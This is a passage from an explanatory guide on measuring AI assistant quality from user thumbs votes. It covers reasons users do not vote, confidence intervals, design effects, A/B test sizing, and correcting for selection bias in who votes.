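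Users may also not vote because they doubt anyone reads the votes. Only one of the 78 non-givers chose this reason, but the option was for people who were "unsatisfied with the performance", so a satisfied user with the same doubt had no suitable answer. Users have some grounds for doubt. Only 11.2% of the 152 respondents who had written comments had heard back from OpenAI, and Au says that companies do not use the vast majority of feedback mechanisms to improve their products. Even so, 79.4% of the survey's respondents expected to give feedback in the future. A lack of reply therefore does not discourage everyone, but most respondents already gave feedback, so the sample probably includes few people who had been discouraged.

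*Feedback by Design* recommends showing users what happens to their feedback, citing research on organizations in which people gave more feedback when the benefits were clear. The researchers did not test this on votes. A company could do so by showing a random half of its users one change that resulted from earlier votes, then comparing the two groups' vote rates.

### Putting a fault into words

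The same study has the best evidence on whether users stay silent because they cannot explain what is wrong. The researchers interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex tasks such as coding and research. They asked what went wrong in conversations and how people tried to correct the chatbot. They used "feedback" to mean mainly these typed corrections, not thumb votes.

Researchers identified four barriers to feedback: users and chatbots lose track of a shared goal, users cannot easily verify what the chatbot tells them, they struggle to say what is wrong, and they give too little detail for the chatbot to fix it. Several participants said they could recognize a bad answer without being able to explain the fault. One knew what they meant but could not phrase it so that the model would understand. Many repeated the request, started a new chat or finished the task themselves.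 Among the five less experienced users, four had not realized they could give feedback, and three said ChatGPT had never asked them for it.

The researchers next built FeedbackGPT, which lets users highlight a passage, comment on it and get help with wording. In the 20-person test, the share of feedback messages that were specific about what to change rose from 66% to 91%. The share that were clear rose from 78% to 85%, which could be due to chance, and people still wrote vague instructions such as "Need one more version". Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

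Trouble with wording is a weak explanation for missing votes, though a good one for missing comments, because a thumbs-down requires no words. It could still reduce voting if users expect a form after the click and want to avoid it. A company can check this by removing the form for a random group of users and seeing whether they cast more thumbs-down votes.

The difficulty of checking answers may matter more for votes. Some interview participants only skimmed long answers, or copied them without checking when short of time. One withheld feedback because they were also learning the subject from the chatbot. A user in that position may have no opinion to give, and a more visible button would at best lead them to guess.

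### What the voter gets out of it

Voting takes a moment and mostly benefits other people. In the invented month, one extra thumbs-down would lower the approval share from 70.0% to 69.9%. If the votes led to a better assistant, everyone would get it, including users who never voted. Economists call this a free-rider problem, and they would expect people to vote less than they would collectively like.

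Some people vote anyway, and the most common motive among survey respondents who had written comments was to contribute to AI development. But these respondents were early enthusiasts for the technology who had taken the trouble to write, so we can learn little from their motives about the users who ignore the buttons.

Some evidence suggests that users would vote more if they benefited personally. Netflix ratings jumped after the switch to thumbs, and viewers may have voted to improve their own recommendations. BlenderBot 3, which had a relatively high vote rate, could respond to a complaint in the conversation and try to recover, so users might benefit immediately. But its users also knew they were trying out a research system, and nobody compared it with a version that did not respond to complaints.

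Singapore's hospital data suggest that people also respond for reasons other than personal gain. Users gave ratings after 17% to 21% of the sessions that needed a live chat with staff, compared with 6% to 7% of those that the chatbot handled alone. Perhaps users felt more obliged to respond when a person had helped them. But these users also had different problems and probably longer sessions, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to that.

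Better design can help users who do not see the buttons, do not know how to use them or dread the form that follows. In the ChatGPT survey, 43.6% of the 78 respondents who did not give feedback were unaware of the option or unsure how to use it. Designers can also reduce interruption by leaving the buttons available without a pop-up, and they can show doubtful users what earlier votes achieved. Design can do much less for the 48.7% who lacked time or interest or were satisfied and saw no need, because they could already vote and had no reason to. The same is true of regular users who have voted before but skip nearly every response, and they probably account for most of the missing votes in a mature product.

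Those users need an incentive to vote, such as usage credits, answers that adapt to their tastes, or an immediate second attempt after a thumbs-down. A second attempt would be the easiest to build into a chat, but it would encourage only dissatisfied users to vote, so the approval share could fall even if the responses were as good as before.

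## Computing an estimate and its sampling error

The calculations below assume that the 600 votes in the invented month are a random sample of the 100,000 responses, and that each vote honestly reports whether the response was helpful. Under these assumptions, the approval share is an unbiased estimate of the helpful share, and the only error is sampling error from having so few votes. Real votes are not a random sample, so the margins of error are minimums that don't include any bias.

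### Three ways to sum up the votes

A team can report the approval share (70% in the invented month), thumbs-down votes per 1,000 responses (1.8), or net votes, which are thumbs up minus thumbs down (240). The responses are equally good in every row of this table, and only the circumstances differ.

| What changes | Up / down | Approval share | Thumbs-down per 1,000 | Net votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
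| Nothing | 420 / 180 | 70% | 1.8 | 240 |
| Traffic doubles | 840 / 360 | 70% | 1.8 | 480 |
| Everyone votes a third less often | 280 / 120 | 70% | 1.2 | 160 |
| Satisfied users vote twice as often | 840 / 180 | 82% | 1.8 | 660 |

Net votes are the worst of the three because they depend mostly on traffic. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, compares an item that has 600 positive and 400 negative ratings with one that has 5,500 and 4,500. The second has more net votes, 1,000 to 200, although only 55% of its ratings are positive, compared with 60% for the first.

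The number of thumbs-down votes per 1,000 responses adjusts for traffic but not for changes in how readily dissatisfied users vote. It equals the vote rate times the share of votes that are negative, here 0.6% × 30% = 0.18%, or 1.8 per 1,000. It is useful for spotting a sudden fault, and it does not change when satisfied users start voting more. Miller argues for dividing by views because people who find something mediocre often don't rate it, so a view without a rating is also informative. That argument is weaker for an assistant, since a user who got exactly what they needed may also leave without voting.

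The approval share is unaffected by traffic or by a general rise or fall in voting, but it misleads when only satisfied or only dissatisfied users change how often they vote, as in the last row. It should still be the main figure, with the thumbs-down rate beside it, because it is the only one of the three that would estimate the helpful share if the responses that get votes were a random sample. But it doesn't show how many votes there were. Two thumbs up out of two votes give 100%, and 100 out of 101 give 99%, but the second is much better evidence of quality.

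### The Wilson interval

A 95% confidence interval gives a range around the observed share, computed by a method that captures the true share in about 95% of repeated samples. For a share *p* of *n* votes, the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.70 and *n* = 600, this comes to (0.7032 ± 0.0368) ÷ 1.0064, or 66.2% to 73.5%. The margin, half the width of the interval, is about 3.7 points.

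The textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives nearly the same answer here, 66.3% to 73.7%, but it fails when there are few votes. If a topic has five votes, all thumbs up, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, implying no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small yes-or-no data sets whose true shares they knew. With 100 data points, the textbook "95%" interval contained the true share only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer points. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one both performed well.

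The formula does not include the number of responses, so 600 votes give the same margin whether they come from 100,000 responses or ten million. A low vote rate reduces precision only by leaving fewer votes. With 60,000 votes, the margin would be about 0.4 points.

The thumbs-down rate can be imprecise even when it is calculated from many responses. For 180 thumbs-down votes in 100,000 responses, the rate is 1.8 per 1,000 and the 95% Wilson interval is 1.6 to 2.1, or about 15% above or below the estimate. Because thumbs-down votes are so rare, the precision depends mainly on how many there are, and collecting more responses helps only if they include more thumbs-down votes.

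### Splitting the votes by topic

Most teams want to know which topics the assistant handles badly. If the 600 votes were spread evenly across 20 topics, each topic would have 30. A topic with 21 thumbs up out of 30 also has an approval share of 70%, but its interval runs from 52% to 83%.

Chance alone can produce all the differences in a ranking of such topics. If the true approval share were 70% in all 20, the highest-scoring topic would typically show about 85% and the lowest about 54%. If a team sent engineers to fix the lowest one, its score would probably rise the next month even if their changes had no effect.

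Miller's solution is to rank items by the lower end of the Wilson interval instead of the raw share. This puts an item with 100 thumbs up out of 101 (lower end 95%) above one with two out of two (34%). The method suits a list of the best items, but a team looking for its worst topics should use the upper end, because ranking by the lower end would fill the bottom of the list with topics that merely have few votes. In the 20-topic example, a topic's upper end would fall below 70% only if it had 16 or fewer thumbs up out of 30.

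*Bayesian Average Ratings* (Miller, 2012) proposes a more flexible, Bayesian method for items with only a few ratings. One simple version gives every topic some imaginary votes, split to match the overall share of thumbs up, say 14 up and 6 down. A topic with 3 real thumbs up out of 10 then scores 17 out of 30, or 57%, instead of 30%. The imaginary votes matter less as real ones accumulate. The number of imaginary votes, here 20, is a judgement about how much topics really differ, and a team should choose it before looking at the ranking.

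It is better not to report an approval share based on very few votes. Arawjo built *evalstats*, a statistics package for small AI evaluations, to give no results for fewer than 15 items (*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, 2026). That cutoff is partly a matter of convenience, but it is reasonable for votes too, because with 15 votes and an approval share near 70%, the margin of error is still about 21 percentage points.

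### Votes from the same user

The Wilson interval assumes that votes are independent. But votes from the same user tend to be similar, because some users vote more generously than others and because a user who asks the same kind of question all week will get answers of similar quality. A second vote from the same user therefore adds less information than a vote from someone new.

The *design effect* is the factor by which this similarity inflates the variance, the square of the standard error. If every voter casts *m* votes and the correlation between two votes by the same user is *r*, then

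design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

When *r* = 0, knowing one of a user's votes doesn't help predict their next, and when *r* = 1, no user ever switches between up and down. With an approval share of 70% and *r* = 0.5, a user who has just voted up has an 85% chance of voting up again, while one who has just voted down has a 35% chance of switching to up.

If 200 users cast the 600 votes, three each, and *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The 600 votes then carry as much information as 300 independent ones. Putting *n* = 300 into the Wilson formula gives an interval of 64.6% to 74.9%, a margin of about 5 points instead of 3.7.

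Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, warn that this formula has limited practical value because real users do not all contribute the same number of observations. Uneven voting increases the margin of error. If 100 of the 200 users cast one vote each and the other 100 cast five each, the average is still three, but the 600 votes carry only as much information as 225 independent votes, and the margin grows to about 6 points.

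A team with a log of who voted can skip *m* and *r* and use the delta method, which Deng and colleagues recommend and Microsoft's testing platform uses daily. For an approval share *p*, the team calculates each user's number of thumbs up minus *p* times that user's number of votes. It then squares these differences, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by the total number of votes to get the standard error. The margin is 1.96 times the standard error.

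One person who votes many times can greatly widen the margin. Suppose a single user cast 40 of the 180 thumbs-down votes and all the other votes came from different people. That user's difference is 0 − 0.7 × 40 = −28, which adds 784 to the sum of squares, while the other 560 voters together add only 106. The margin becomes almost 10 points. The formula is only rough when one person has this much influence, but the wide margin is still a useful sign that the estimate is imprecise. The team should also report the share without that user.

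In Deng and colleagues' simulation of 1,000 users with uneven activity, the standard error averaged 0.0052 when the calculation ignored which user each observation came from. The true figure was 0.0090, and the delta method gave 0.0091. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies essentially the same correction to test questions that come in groups. On one reading test, with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the naive one, but on another it was only 10% larger. A team therefore has to estimate the size of the correction from its own data.

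Han and colleagues tested two models on live assistants. They assigned users at random but computed their error as if each of a million prompts per version were independent. Their milder model raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, with a *p*-value of 0.034, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 3.4% of the time. A design effect of 1.2 would raise the *p*-value above the usual 5% threshold. People who give hearts probably give them repeatedly, so the 9.7% rise is weak evidence that the model had an effect. The 28% rise from their more aggressive model would remain significant with a design effect of up to about 9.

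Zhang and colleagues allowed for correlation between votes from the same user by sorting users into 1,000 buckets, giving each version of the design tool 100 buckets, and basing their intervals on the buckets. If all 796 thumbs-down votes had been independent, the interval for the change would have run from a fall of about 27% to a fall of about 3%, and the new version would have looked clearly better. The published interval includes zero and is about one and a half times as wide, which corresponds to a design effect of about 2.3.

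### How many votes an A/B test needs

Comparing two versions takes many more votes than describing one, because both shares are uncertain and the difference between them is usually small. The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. For 80% power and the usual 5% threshold, the number of votes needed for each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

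Distinguishing an approval share of 70% from one of 72% requires about 8,100 votes per version (7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.2016) ÷ 0.0004). If 0.6% of responses receive a vote, each version would have to produce about 1.3 million responses.

| Approval shares to tell apart | Votes per version | Responses per version at a 0.6% vote rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 71% | 32,600 | 5.4 million |
| 70% and 72% | 8,100 | 1.3 million |
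| 70% and 75% | 1,250 | 208,000 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 | 48,000 |

With the invented assistant's 100,000 responses a month split between two versions, detecting a two-point improvement would take more than two years. One month of data would be enough to reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. A design effect of 2 would double every number in the table.

Detecting a change in the thumbs-down rate would take more responses than detecting it in the approval share, because the approval share uses both kinds of vote. If the vote rate stayed at 0.6%, a rise in approval from 70% to 72% would lower the thumbs-down rate from 1.80 to 1.68 per 1,000 responses, and detecting that drop would take about 1.9 million responses per version.

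A measure that covers every response needs far less traffic. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a test of a customer-service assistant with only about 1,300 users per version. The share of responses that transferred users to a human agent at their request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and the 95% interval for the fall, 0.9 to 4.1 points, excluded zero. The same test did not show whether more users solved their problems without help, because the interval for that change ran from a 2-point drop to a 12-point rise.

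### Running the test and reading the charts

A team should assign versions of the assistant by user rather than by response, because a person who sees both versions might vote on one out of annoyance with the other. The analysis must then account for which votes came from the same user. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) points out that treating each user's observations as independent underestimates the variance, which makes a team more likely to mistake chance differences for improvements.

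The team should also choose its main figure and the test's end date before the test starts. The approval share can be calculated by counting every vote equally or every user equally, and the first gives heavy voters more influence. In Deng and colleagues' simulation, where heavy users had higher scores, the average over all observations was 0.667, while a common statistical model that gives light users more weight gave an estimate of 0.547. Either can be sensible to measure, but the team shouldn't pick whichever favours the new version. Stopping early is risky for a similar reason. Zhang and colleagues saw a rise in users asking the tool to correct its work nine days into their test, but the rise disappeared over the full 54 days.

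Making many comparisons produces false alarms in the same way. If two versions are equally good and the team tests each of 20 topics separately at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is about 64%. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes A/B tests of many candidate models and acknowledges that its significance levels do not control false positives across the whole search. It also notes that a nonsignificant result does not show that two versions are equal. With a few hundred votes per version, a test could miss even a large loss of quality.

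Merging the 20 topics into four groups of 150 votes would cut the margin of error from 16 points to about 7 and leave only four comparisons. High ratings on one topic can mask low ratings on another in the same group, so each group should contain topics that the same team would fix in the same way.

Changes in a weekly chart can also be sampling error. With about 150 votes a week, the invented assistant's approval share has a margin of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two weeks has a margin of about 10 points, or 15 with a design effect of 2. A drop from 73% to 66% is therefore not a reason to investigate unless other evidence also suggests a decline, or the drop lasts long enough to exceed the margin when the weeks are combined.

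A change larger than the margin of error is probably not due to chance, but it can still have causes other than the assistant. When Google Labs replaced the model behind its design tool midway through the test, the old version's thumbs-down rate fell from 0.270 to 0.171 per 1,000 screens. Zhang and colleagues do not attribute the whole drop to the new model, because traffic and the season had also changed.

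## Allowing for who votes and when

If the 600 votes are not a random sample of the month's 100,000 responses, the same 420 thumbs up and 180 thumbs down could come from an excellent assistant or a mediocre one, depending on how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to vote.

### From votes to the helpful share

Let *h* be the helpful share, *a* the chance that a user votes after a helpful response, and *b* the chance that a user votes after an unhelpful one. Assume that people vote truthfully, so that helpful responses receive only thumbs up and unhelpful ones only thumbs down. Out of *N* responses, the helpful ones then produce *N* × *h* × *a* thumbs up, and the unhelpful ones produce *N* × (1 − *h*) × *b* thumbs down. Dividing one by the other removes *N*, and rearranging gives

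*h* ÷ (1 − *h*) = (thumbs up ÷ thumbs down) × (*b* ÷ *a*)

The left side is the odds that a response is helpful. Odds of 9 mean nine helpful responses for every unhelpful one, or a helpful share of 90%. The ratio *b*/*a* is how many times as likely users are to vote after an unhelpful response as after a helpful one.

| | Excellent assistant | Mediocre assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful responses | 90,000 | 50,000 |
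| Chance of a vote after a helpful response (*a*) | 0.467% | 0.84% |
| Thumbs up | 420 | 420 |
| Unhelpful responses | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of a vote after an unhelpful response (*b*) | 1.8% | 0.36% |
| Thumbs down | 180 | 180 |
| *b*/*a* | 3.86 | 0.43 |
| Odds of a helpful response | 2.33 × 3.86 = 9 | 2.33 × 0.43 = 1 |
| Helpful share | 90% | 50% |

Both assistants have a vote rate of 0.6% and an approval share of 70%, so a team can't tell from the counts which one it has. The approval share equals the helpful share only if *b*/*a* is 1, meaning that happy and unhappy users are equally likely to vote. If unhappy users are twice as likely as happy users to vote, the helpful share is 82%, and if they are half as likely, it is 54%.

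Without assuming anything about *a* and *b*, a team can still set limits on the helpful share. The 420 responses with a thumbs-up were helpful, and the 180 with a thumbs-down were not. The other 99,400 could all have failed or all have helped, so the helpful share lies somewhere between 0.42% and 99.82%. Both extremes are implausible, but ruling them out takes information that is not in the votes. Morandi and Viswanathan reach the same conclusion by counting unknowns. They point out that for any topic, a team observes only the number of votes and the number that are positive, but needs three quantities, the helpful share and the two chances of voting, so infinitely many combinations fit the observed numbers equally well.

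### How little 600 votes can be worth

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula for the error of any sample average, whether or not the sample is random. As Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes it, in slightly different notation,

sample average − true average = ρ × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between that quantity and being in the sample. In a random sample, ρ is zero on average.

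For votes, the quantity is 1 when a response is helpful and 0 when it is not, so σ = √(*h*(1 − *h*)). The excellent assistant has *h* = 90%, so σ = 0.3. With *f* = 0.006, the middle term is 12.9. The assistant's approval share is 20 points too low, so −0.20 = ρ × 12.9 × 0.3, and ρ is about −0.05.

A correlation of −0.05 here means that unhappy users are almost four times as likely to vote. The correlation is close to zero only because votes are rare. Even if all 600 votes had been thumbs down, it would have been just −0.23.

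The 600 votes give an estimate about as accurate as honest verdicts on two randomly chosen responses would. The average squared error of a random sample of *n* responses is about σ²/*n*, or 0.09/*n*, and the squared error of the votes is 0.20² = 0.04. The two are equal when *n* = 2.25. For the mediocre assistant, the equivalent random sample is about six responses.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support. With a correlation that size, the stated preferences of 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

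More traffic does not fix the problem. With 60,000 votes from ten million responses, the excellent assistant's approval share would still be 20 points too low, but the smaller margin of error would make the team more confident in the wrong figure. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

No one can calculate ρ from the votes alone, because it depends on how the responses with votes differ from those without. Pollsters can calculate it after an election, when the result is known, and use it as a guide for the next election. An assistant's team has no such result, so it has to estimate ρ by obtaining judgements on a random sample of responses.

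### A higher approval share from an equally helpful version

Selection bias can also mislead a team that only wants to know which of two versions is better. Suppose a new version of the excellent assistant still helps with 90% of requests, but satisfied users become more likely to vote, raising *a* from 0.467% to 0.8%. With *b* unchanged, the new version gets 720 thumbs up and 180 thumbs down per 100,000 responses. Its approval share is 80% instead of 70%, and the team would probably release it as a clear improvement.

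This could happen because the new version has a warmer tone, or because it pleases people more on tasks where the old one was already good enough. Suppose 10,000 of the old version's 90,000 helpful responses delighted users and got a thumbs up 3% of the time, while the other 80,000 were adequate and got one 0.15% of the time. That makes 300 + 120 = 420 thumbs up. If the new version delights users on 10,000 of the tasks where the old one was adequate, the total becomes 600 + 105 = 705, and the approval share is again about 80%. Some teams would want to reward that, but the share of responses that are helpful hasn't changed.

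The trap can be detected in this case because the vote rate jumps from 0.6% to 0.9%. If a real improvement had raised the approval share to 80% with *a* and *b* unchanged, the helpful share would have had to be 93.9%, and the version would have received about 438 thumbs up and 110 thumbs down. The vote rate would have fallen to 0.55%, because users vote most often on unhelpful responses and there would have been fewer of them.

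Looking at each thumb separately is safer than looking at the overall vote rate. For the mediocre assistant, whose satisfied users vote more, a real improvement would raise the vote rate even if voting habits didn't change. But if *a* and *b* stay the same, an increase in helpfulness must raise thumbs-up votes per 1,000 responses and lower thumbs-down votes, whichever group votes more. In the trap, thumbs-up votes rise from 4.2 to 7.2 per 1,000 while thumbs-down votes stay at 1.8, so the team knows that voting habits have changed.

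The check fails when *a* and *b* move in opposite directions. If *a* rises to 0.533% and *b* falls to 1.2%, the excellent assistant gets 480 thumbs up and 120 thumbs down. The approval share is 80%, the vote rate is still 0.6%, and the assistant is no more helpful than before. A real improvement from 70% to 80% would produce the same counts if users voted on 0.6% of good and bad responses alike. An update that makes wrong answers sound more convincing could have this effect, because fewer users would notice the errors.

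The check can also miss small shifts. If *a* rises by a tenth, the approval share goes from 70% to 72%, but an increase from 420 to 462 thumbs up could be due to chance. And a change in the vote rate is not always a bad sign, because larger buttons could raise *a* and *b* by the same proportion.

### Do unhappy users vote more?

People who work with feedback often say that unhappy users vote more. This could mean that thumbs down outnumber thumbs up, which is easy to check, or that *b* is greater than *a*, which is hard to check.

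Thumbs up sometimes outnumber thumbs down. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes an AI tool that comments on research papers. Over thirteen weeks, its users saw 27,587 comments and voted on 690 of them, with 407 votes up and 283 down, a ratio of 1.44. Even so, *b* could be greater than *a*, depending on how many of the comments were helpful. If 80% were, the odds formula gives a *b*/*a* of 4 ÷ 1.44, or about 2.8. If 40% were, *b*/*a* would be about 0.5.

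Users of this tool could also mark a comment as resolved, and they did so for 41% of the comments they had voted down and 24% of those they had voted up. The researchers think some people marked comments as resolved to dismiss ones they disagreed with. Other annoyed users may have dismissed a comment without voting. When a product offers another way to dismiss a bad response, *b* is likely to be lower.

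The evidence that unhappy users speak up more comes mainly from their messages, not their votes. In the Cider Chat logs, Nam and colleagues classified about 7% of developers' messages as negative and 1% as positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that, in two large collections of chatbot conversations, positive feedback was rare but later messages often contained negative feedback. But votes may be less lopsided than messages, because a written complaint can get the user a better answer, unlike praise or a thumbs-down.

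A satisfied user may still complain. In *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback*, Loop, Bertram and colleagues (2026) studied comments from surveys of SAP's software users. They note that people may report high satisfaction and then use the comment box to describe one isolated fault. If users treat the thumbs-down the same way, they will give it to some responses that helped.

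Cider conversations with negative messages averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive conversations and four for neutral ones. If frustrated users vote late in a long struggle, a small number of difficult conversations could account for many of the thumbs-down votes. But feedback was concentrated in later messages in only one of the two chatbot collections, and was spread more evenly in the other. A product's first users are often the people most inclined to like it, so the approval share may gradually fall as others arrive. Frequent users also cast more of the votes, and their tasks may differ from everyone else's.

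The kind of failure also affects whether people vote. In the eBay study by Frik and colleagues, participants readily chose the thumbs for an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. Some who thought they had hit a technical fault looked elsewhere, and some wanted to tell the chatbot directly. So *b* is an average over failures that may differ greatly in how likely people are to vote on them, and it can change when the mix of failures changes.

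### What silence meant on eBay

The most careful estimate of how satisfied people are when they leave no rating comes from a study of online auctions, *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2008). In the 2006 working paper of the same name, which covers 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins in 2002, buyers left a comment on 68% of the sales, and 99% of their comments were positive.

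At the time, buyers and sellers could both rate each other. In the simplest version of the model, each trader has a good, mediocre or bad outcome and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. Counting silence, each side has four options, so there are sixteen possible patterns per sale. The frequencies of these patterns provide enough equations to solve for fifteen unknowns: how common each of the nine pairs of outcomes is, and how likely each side is to report each of its three outcomes. The method works because one trader's comment gives some information about sales where the other was silent.

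A fuller version also uses the order and timing of the comments. It estimates that 79% of buyers were satisfied, 20% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% were very dissatisfied. Before hearing from the seller, a satisfied buyer had a 68% chance of leaving a comment, and a mildly dissatisfied one had a 3% chance. The estimate for very dissatisfied buyers was 79%, but because there were so few of them, the 95% interval ran from 52% to 97%. These estimates imply that satisfied buyers were about 13 times as likely to comment as the two dissatisfied groups combined.

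On eBay, unhappy people commented much less, partly because the other side could answer back. Once a seller had left a positive comment, satisfied buyers became about three times as likely to post their own, while mildly dissatisfied buyers became about a third as likely to report their disappointment. An assistant doesn't rate its users, so they have no such reason to be kind. The method also can't be used on thumbs votes, because they come from only one side.

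Mildly disappointed users of an assistant probably stay silent, as mildly disappointed buyers do, because an answer that is slightly off gives them little reason to react. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) presents a later, related model of eBay in which buyers are more likely to leave a rating when the sale has taught them something about the seller. If users of an assistant behave the same way, they will be more likely to vote when an answer surprises them. Satisfied users would then vote less as they come to expect good answers, and the approval share could fall even though the assistant remained just as helpful.

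For AI assistants, the largest reported gap is in the opposite direction. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployment in which 34% of the feedback was positive but the "recovered true quality" was 83%, which would make *b*/*a* about 9.5. Their source is *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), which proposes its own correction method. The word "recovered" suggests that the 83% came from such a correction and not from independent ratings, so the figure is weak evidence that the gap was real.

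A team can't use either ratio for its own assistant. With eBay's ratio, the invented assistant's helpful share would be 15%, and with the ratio from this deployment it would be 96%. Unhappy users probably vote more on many assistants, since nothing discourages them and they have something to complain about. But no one has published *a* and *b* for a major assistant, and whether unhappy users vote more may well differ between products.

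### Reweighting the votes

If some kinds of responses get more votes than others, a team can weight each vote by one divided by its estimated chance of occurring. Suppose the invented month had 40,000 coding and 60,000 writing responses.

| | Responses | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Vote rate | Approval share | Weight per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40,000 | 240 | 160 | 1% | 60% | 100 |
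| Writing | 60,000 | 180 | 20 | 0.33% | 90% | 300 |

Coding supplies two-thirds of the votes but only 40% of the responses. The weighted estimate is (240 × 100 + 180 × 300) ÷ 100,000 = 78%, while the raw approval share is 70%. Adding 40% of coding's approval share to 60% of writing's gives the same answer. Statisticians call this second calculation *post-stratification*, which means adjusting results to the known make-up of a population. It works well when there are a few large groups. Weights from a statistical model can account for more factors, such as device, language, length of conversation and how often the user has voted before.

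Both methods assume that within each group, helpful and unhelpful responses are equally likely to receive a vote. If unhappy users are three times as likely to vote as happy ones in both groups, the true shares are 82% for coding and 96% for writing, and the overall helpful share is 91%, not 78%. A team can't test this assumption with votes alone. It can try finer groups and check whether the estimate changes, but even a stable estimate could be wrong.

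Weighting also reduces precision. The 600 weighted votes carry about as much information as 455 equally weighted ones, and the loss grows when a few votes have very large weights. Weighting cannot represent a group that has no votes, such as users on a company account that has switched the buttons off.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested such corrections on simulated votes. They took answers from a public collection scored by GPT-4 and counted scores of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, which made 62.5% of the answers satisfactory. They sorted the prompts into 18 topics and generated votes with known biases. When only the topic affected voting, the raw approval share was off by 2.5 points, and weighting by topic cut the error to 0.2. When dissatisfied users were also up to ten times as likely to vote, the raw share was 26%, and weighting raised it only to 38%. In repeated simulations, a more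 elaborate model with the same assumption produced fifty 95% intervals, each about six points wide, and none contained the true value.

Sharma and colleagues faced the same limit with real votes when they tried to explain why troubling conversations had become more common among the Claude conversations that users voted on. The riskiest subjects had become more common, but troubling conversations had also increased within those subjects, so a change in topics could not explain the whole rise. A change in who was voting remained one possible cause.

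### Assuming how much more unhappy users vote

Another approach is to make an assumption about *b*/*a* and apply the odds formula. Morandi and Viswanathan used a flexible version of this approach in their best model. They assumed that users vote on roughly 7% of satisfactory answers and are roughly 2.5 times as likely to vote on unsatisfactory ones, and let both figures vary by topic. The model's estimate was 55%, much closer to the true 62.5%, with an interval from 38% to 72%. The interval contained the true value in all 50 repeated simulations.

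This result is less impressive than it looks, because the guesses were close to what the simulation used. The simulation drew the chance of voting on satisfactory answers uniformly from 2% to 12%, which averages 7%. A real team won't know how good its guess is. When simulated users were no more likely to vote if dissatisfied, the correction made the estimate worse. The model was off by 12.5 points, while the raw approval share was off by only 2.5.

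For teams starting from scratch, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that about half of the responses are satisfactory and setting *b*/*a* to the number of thumbs down divided by the number of thumbs up. In the odds formula, these two ratios cancel and give a helpful share of 50%, whatever the votes. They argue that their model allows enough uncertainty around the guess to absorb errors in it. The uncertainty widens the interval, but the guess still pulls the estimate toward 50%.

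Trying a range of ratios and reporting all the results is more honest. Morandi and Viswanathan say that negative feedback is typically 1.5 to 6 times as likely as positive feedback, although they name no source. For the invented month, this range gives a helpful share between 78% and 93%. That is useful if the team only needs to know whether the share is above 75%, but not if it needs to choose between two good versions.

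### Asking a random sample

The company can also pick responses at random and ask the users who received them whether the responses helped. Suppose it asks about 2,000 responses, 20% of the users reply, and 80% of those who reply are satisfied. That gives 320 satisfied users, 80 dissatisfied users and 1,600 who didn't reply. The satisfied share of all 2,000 could then be anywhere from 16% (320 / 2,000), if everyone who didn't reply was dissatisfied, to 96% (1,920 / 2,000), if they were all satisfied.

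The bounds are still 80 points apart, and sampling error in the 2,000 would widen them a little. Real surveys can also leave wide bounds. *Sounding Board* (2018) describes a chatbot that competed on Amazon's Alexa platform, which asked users to rate every conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. Over one month, users rated 43% of the 160,210 conversations that lasted three turns or more, and 77% of these ratings were 3 or higher. Depending on how users would have rated the rest, between 33% and 90% of all the conversations would have earned at least a 3.

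A higher response rate alone does not remove the bias. If 90% of users were satisfied but the dissatisfied were 3.86 times as likely to reply, 70% of the replies would be positive, whether 0.6% or 20% of users replied. The survey helps only if it makes satisfied and dissatisfied users more equally likely to reply. This is plausible, because the company chooses when to ask and reaches people who would never have looked for a button. Offering a reward can also draw in people who would otherwise ignore the request, though the reward may change what their answers mean.

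The survey's other advantage is that the company knows who did not reply and can contact them again. It could pick 200 of the 1,600 at random and try harder to reach them, with reminders, a one-tap question or a phone call. If 120 of them answer and 108 are satisfied, then between 54% and 94% of the original non-respondents are satisfied, depending on the 80 who haven't answered. Adding the original replies puts the figure for everyone between 59% and 91%, again before allowing for chance. A few more rounds of follow-up could narrow this range further, but each takes more effort than the last.

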